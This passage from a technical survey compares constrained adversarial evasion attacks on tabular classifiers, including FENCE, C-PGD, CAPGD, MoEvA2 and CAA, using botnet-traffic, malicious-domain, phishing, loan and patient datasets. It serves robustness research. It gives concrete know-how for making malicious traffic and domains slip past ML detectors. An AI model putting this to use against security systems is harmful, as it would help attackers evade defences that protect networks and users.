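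Choosing better free variables can help with some of this. For the result codes in the malicious-domain data, the search could move the four counts and compute the total and all four fractions from them, which would enforce all five equalities. The counts would still need rounding. Minima and maxima are harder because they depend on individual connections that the feature vector doesn't list. Someone also has to write a formula for every dependent feature and make sure the computed values stay in range.

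### Penalties for broken rules

A penalty needs only a measure of how badly a record breaks a rule. The simplest version adds the squared violation to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) + ρ · (violation)²

The attack can still break the rule, but pays for it. In the two-feature detector, the violation is a − b. If c is large enough for the attack to reach the boundary, the results are:

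| ρ | Attack's output | Gap between a and b | κ needed for averaging to work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.88, 1.08) | 0.2 | 13 |
| 1 | (0.851, 1.037) | 0.186 | 4.3 |
| 10 | (0.706, 0.819) | 0.113 | 0.62 |
| 100 | (0.526, 0.549) | 0.023 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | (0.485, 0.488) | 0.0026 | 0.0065 |

The gap shrinks as ρ grows but never closes, because a small violation adds almost nothing to a squared penalty. For the same reason, an L2 attack also changes features that barely help it. The last column shows that combining a penalty, a small κ and a final repair works on this detector, whereas repair alone needed a κ of 13.

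Raising ρ slows plain gradient descent. At ρ = 1,000, the objective curves about 2,000 times more sharply across the rule than along it. Gradient descent then needs tiny steps to avoid overshooting the rule repeatedly, and those steps make slow progress along it.

Penalising the absolute violation |a − b| instead can reduce it to zero. On this detector, a weight of 5.2 is enough. But the penalty's slope doesn't shrink near the rule, so a gradient step tends to jump from one side to the other.

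Nishad and colleagues use augmented Lagrange multipliers, which add a second term for each rule. If a violation remains after a round of the search, that term's multiplier grows in proportion to it. With ρ fixed at 10, this cuts the gap in the two-feature detector from 0.113 to 0.064, 0.036 and 0.020 over the first four rounds. Their method looks for the smallest L2 change, as Carlini-Wagner does. One version finds a single perturbation for many records, and another works on one record at a time.

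Simonetto and colleagues turned penalties into a general tool by defining a small language for rules, with a translation for each construct:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A ≤ B | max(0, A − B) |
| A = B | \|A − B\| |
| Both of two rules | Sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | Smaller of their penalties |

For example, a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. A record with a term of 40 months, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of min(4, 20) + 2 = 6.

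Their gradient attack, C-PGD, subtracts these penalties from the loss that projected gradient descent maximises. The formula gives every rule the same weight, so without rescaling, a rule about large numbers can outweigh one about small numbers. As mentioned earlier, C-PGD found few feasible evasions on the loan data and none on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet failure to that data's 360 rules, whose gradients sometimes point in opposite directions.

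### Repairing after each step

A repair that fails when applied once at the end can succeed if the attack applies it after every step. In the two-feature detector, the first step from (1, 1) goes to (0.88, 1.08), and averaging brings the record to (0.98, 0.98). The detector still flags it, but both features are 0.02 lower than at the start. After 26 rounds, the record reaches (0.48, 0.48).

The choice of repair matters as much as before. If the attack copies the value of a to b, it crosses the boundary in the fifth round, but if it copies b to a, every round makes the record look more malicious.

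For linear equalities, projecting each step onto the nearest valid point amounts to following the part of the gradient that runs along the surface where the rules hold. Nonlinear rules are harder to combine with a distance limit, because moving a point back toward the original can break them. Suppose a record's total must equal its count times its average, and the attack changes the count, total and average from (3, 1,200, 400) to (4, 2,000, 500), which is also valid but too far away. Moving halfway back along a straight line gives (3.5, 1,600, 450), which breaks the rule because 3.5 × 450 is 1,575.

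### FENCE

FENCE, the method that Chernikova and Oprea developed, avoids this by shortening one feature's step and recalculating the others. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every feature that may change, and pick the feature with the largest.
2. If it is independent, move it along the gradient, then pull the record back if it has passed the distance limit.
3. If it belongs to a family of dependent features, move the family's representative feature and recalculate the rest.
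4. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the representative's step and recalculate the family, repeating until the record is close enough.
5. Take the chosen feature off the list. Stop if the network predicts the target class, and otherwise go back to step 1.

FENCE recalculates features differently for each kind of rule. For a ratio, it limits one feature to a range set by the other. For statistics, it divides the new total by the count and compares the newly added value with the old minimum and maximum.

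Step 4 of the pseudocode mistakenly tries the smaller step without first restoring the old value, so halving the step would move the record further away. The text describes backtracking, which is presumably what the code does.

FENCE guarantees only the rules in its update functions, which someone has to write for each application. It also uses less information than substitution, because the algorithm as printed moves the representative feature using only that feature's own slope and doesn't apply the chain rule through the features that depend on it. In the example with 3 connections and 1,200 bytes, if the byte total were the representative feature, FENCE would lower it, and the recalculated average would then raise the margin.

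### Why the penalty objective did worse

Chernikova and Oprea ran FENCE with two objectives. The projected form minimises the "malicious" logit Z₁ within a fixed distance. The other is the Carlini-Wagner-style penalty, ‖δ‖₂ + c · max(0, Z₁). Both keep the features consistent. On the domain classifier, their success rates were:

| Direction | Distance limit | Projected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
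| Malicious to benign | 5 | 89% | 70% |
| Malicious to benign | 20 | 98.3% | 79% |
| Benign to malicious | 20 | 92% | 95% |

Feasibility can't explain the gap in the first two rows, since both versions enforce it. The most likely reason is how Chernikova and Oprea set c. Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable c for each input, whereas the penalty version of FENCE used one value per model, never above 1. With an unsquared distance, an attack on a linear model leaves the input unchanged until c exceeds 1 divided by the length of the gradient. The attack would therefore need a larger c than the experiment used in any domain where the logit's gradient is shorter than 1.

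FENCE picks the largest gradient, which may add to the problem. The slope of ‖δ‖₂ is zero in a feature that hasn't changed, but can be as large as 1 in one that has. If the logit's slopes are small, the largest gradient can belong to a family that FENCE has already moved, and the next update pushes that family back towards the original. This follows from the printed algorithm, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

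The test also favours the projected form because it counts successes within a fixed distance, regardless of how much of that distance an attack uses. At distance 5, the penalty version's perturbations averaged 2.76 in length, against 3.20 for the projected version. This difference isn't clear evidence that the penalty version finds shorter evasions, because the averages may cover only successful attacks, in which case the penalty version's average leaves out more of the difficult domains.

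The penalty version did slightly better in the benign-to-malicious direction, shown in the last row of the table, so we can't conclude that penalties are simply worse. The problems with c and with the largest gradient should apply in that direction too, unless the logit is steeper around benign domains. Chernikova and Oprea don't explain the reversal.

### CAPGD: the same constraints with a better optimiser

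The 2024 paper *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested whether a gradient attack could handle feature constraints better than C-PGD by keeping the penalties and changing the optimiser. Its attack, CAPGD, halves the step size when progress stalls, adds momentum, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After each step, it repairs any equality that has a single feature on the left-hand side by setting that feature to the value of the right-hand side. This repair doesn't guarantee that the other relations hold.

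The paper tested CAPGD on five network architectures and four datasets: phishing URLs, loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients. It reports robust accuracy, the share of records the model still classifies correctly under attack. An example that breaks a rule counts as correctly classified, so only feasible evasions lower the score. CAPGD succeeded on every record where at least one of two earlier gradient attacks did, and on 6,597 more where both failed.

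Much of the improvement came from the optimiser. On the patient data, CAPGD lowered TabNet's robust accuracy from 79.7% to 10.2%, but only to 42.3% without the adaptive step size. Removing the repair made a clear difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. The loan data has nonlinear equations, such as the formula for the monthly instalment, and a penalty alone would leave them slightly violated.

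CAPGD still failed on every botnet model. Raising the number of iterations from 10 to 100 didn't help, and neither did a larger distance limit.

FENCE, which also follows gradients, had reached 99% at distance 16 on a classifier with the same 756 botnet features. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the networks, distance scales and lists of rules differ. But they suggest that adding up hundreds of penalties causes more of the difficulty than using gradients does. FENCE doesn't have to balance those penalties, because it changes one port's features together and recalculates them. However, FENCE needs code written for that dataset, whereas CAPGD takes any list of rules in its language.

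### Searching without gradients

The other attack by Simonetto and colleagues, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules. In each generation, it combines features from pairs of candidates, changes some of them at random, and keeps the candidates that do best on three goals: fooling the model, staying close to the original and breaking no rules. The random changes don't alter immutable features, and they stay within the limits on individual features.

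The genetic search suits categorical features because it can switch a candidate from TCP to UDP in one move. A gradient method has to pass through values such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) or rely on rounding. The genetic search also doesn't need differentiable constraints, since it only compares which of two candidates violates them less. It uses the model's score but not its gradient, so it works on decision trees. On four random forests, it found feasible evasions for 5.41% to 41.51% of records.

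Keeping the three goals separate also lets the search retain both candidates that obey the rules but don't yet fool the model and candidates that fool the model but break a rule. A later generation can combine them. C-PGD instead adds the goals into a single sum, so progress on one can cancel progress on another.

Simonetto and colleagues tested non-differentiable rules as a possible defence. They added binary features that equal 1 when exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and retrained the networks. On the loan data, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero, while MoEvA2's fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%. On the botnet data, however, MoEvA2's rate fell from 100% to zero.

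That last result may overstate how well the defence works. The new features are fixed functions of the old ones, so an attack could compute them by substitution instead of relying on random changes to produce the right values. Until someone tries this, it is unclear whether the retrained botnet model resists feasible changes or only this search.

Genetic search is slow, so *Constrained Adaptive Attack* combined the two approaches. Its attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails. The table gives robust accuracy as a simple average over the five architectures, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

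| Data | Relations between features | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 14 | 93.4% | 91.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| Loans | 10 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Intensive care | 30 | 76.5% | 75.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% |

CAPGD does about as well as the genetic search, MoEvA2, on the first two datasets and better on patient data, usually in a few seconds. On one phishing model, CAPGD took 1 second, CAA took 17 seconds and MoEvA2 took 75 seconds. On botnet traffic, CAA's gradient stage adds time without finding any adversarial examples.

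The botnet average combines very different results for individual models. MoEvA2 brought TabNet down from 96.1% to zero but had no effect on two of the other architectures. Two models that had partly resisted the attack also fell to zero when the search ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, so they had seemed robust only because the search stopped too early. The two models that were unaffected at first still resisted the longer search, which may mean they are robust or the search is still too weak.

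Running the search for more generations doesn't always help. On one loan model, 1,000 generations gave a worse result than 100, because the algorithm has to drop candidates in each generation and sometimes dropped valid evasions. A population ten times as large fixed this but took 3.4 times as long.

An attack that respects constraints should succeed less often than one that ignores them, even with a perfect search, because the nearest feasible evasion is at least as far away as the nearest evasion of any kind. Sheatsley and colleagues found that enforcing learned constraints raised model accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Such a gain may come partly from real protection and partly from a weaker search, and we can't tell how much each contributes from accuracy alone.

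### Attacks and benchmarks since 2024

TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, supplies datasets with their feature ranges and relations so researchers can test attacks against the same rules. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) used the benchmark's loan data to compare ordinary projected gradient descent, C-PGD, CAPGD and a new method that repeatedly refines examples. The paper reports that the new method fooled the network as often as the others, and that its examples followed the rules far more closely.

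It measures rule-following by the sum of squared violations of six relations. This sum reflects how far examples are from obeying the rules, but not how many obey them, so it can't replace a feasible success rate. A method that breaks every rule slightly could score better than one that returns mostly valid records and a few that violate the rules badly.

CAPGD and CAA are also used to test newer models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies both to models pretrained for use on many different tables. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses CaFA for tabular data.

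Other recent work assumes that the attacker sees only the model's decisions. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) proposes an attack of this kind for tables that mix numbers and categories. In November 2026, Silva and colleagues published constrained versions of two older attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

Their results show that an attack can avoid gradients and still produce invalid categories. The original HopSkipJump uses only the model's decisions, yet it returned values as high as 247,739 for a categorical feature describing a connection's state. The constrained version kept the categories valid and took little extra time.
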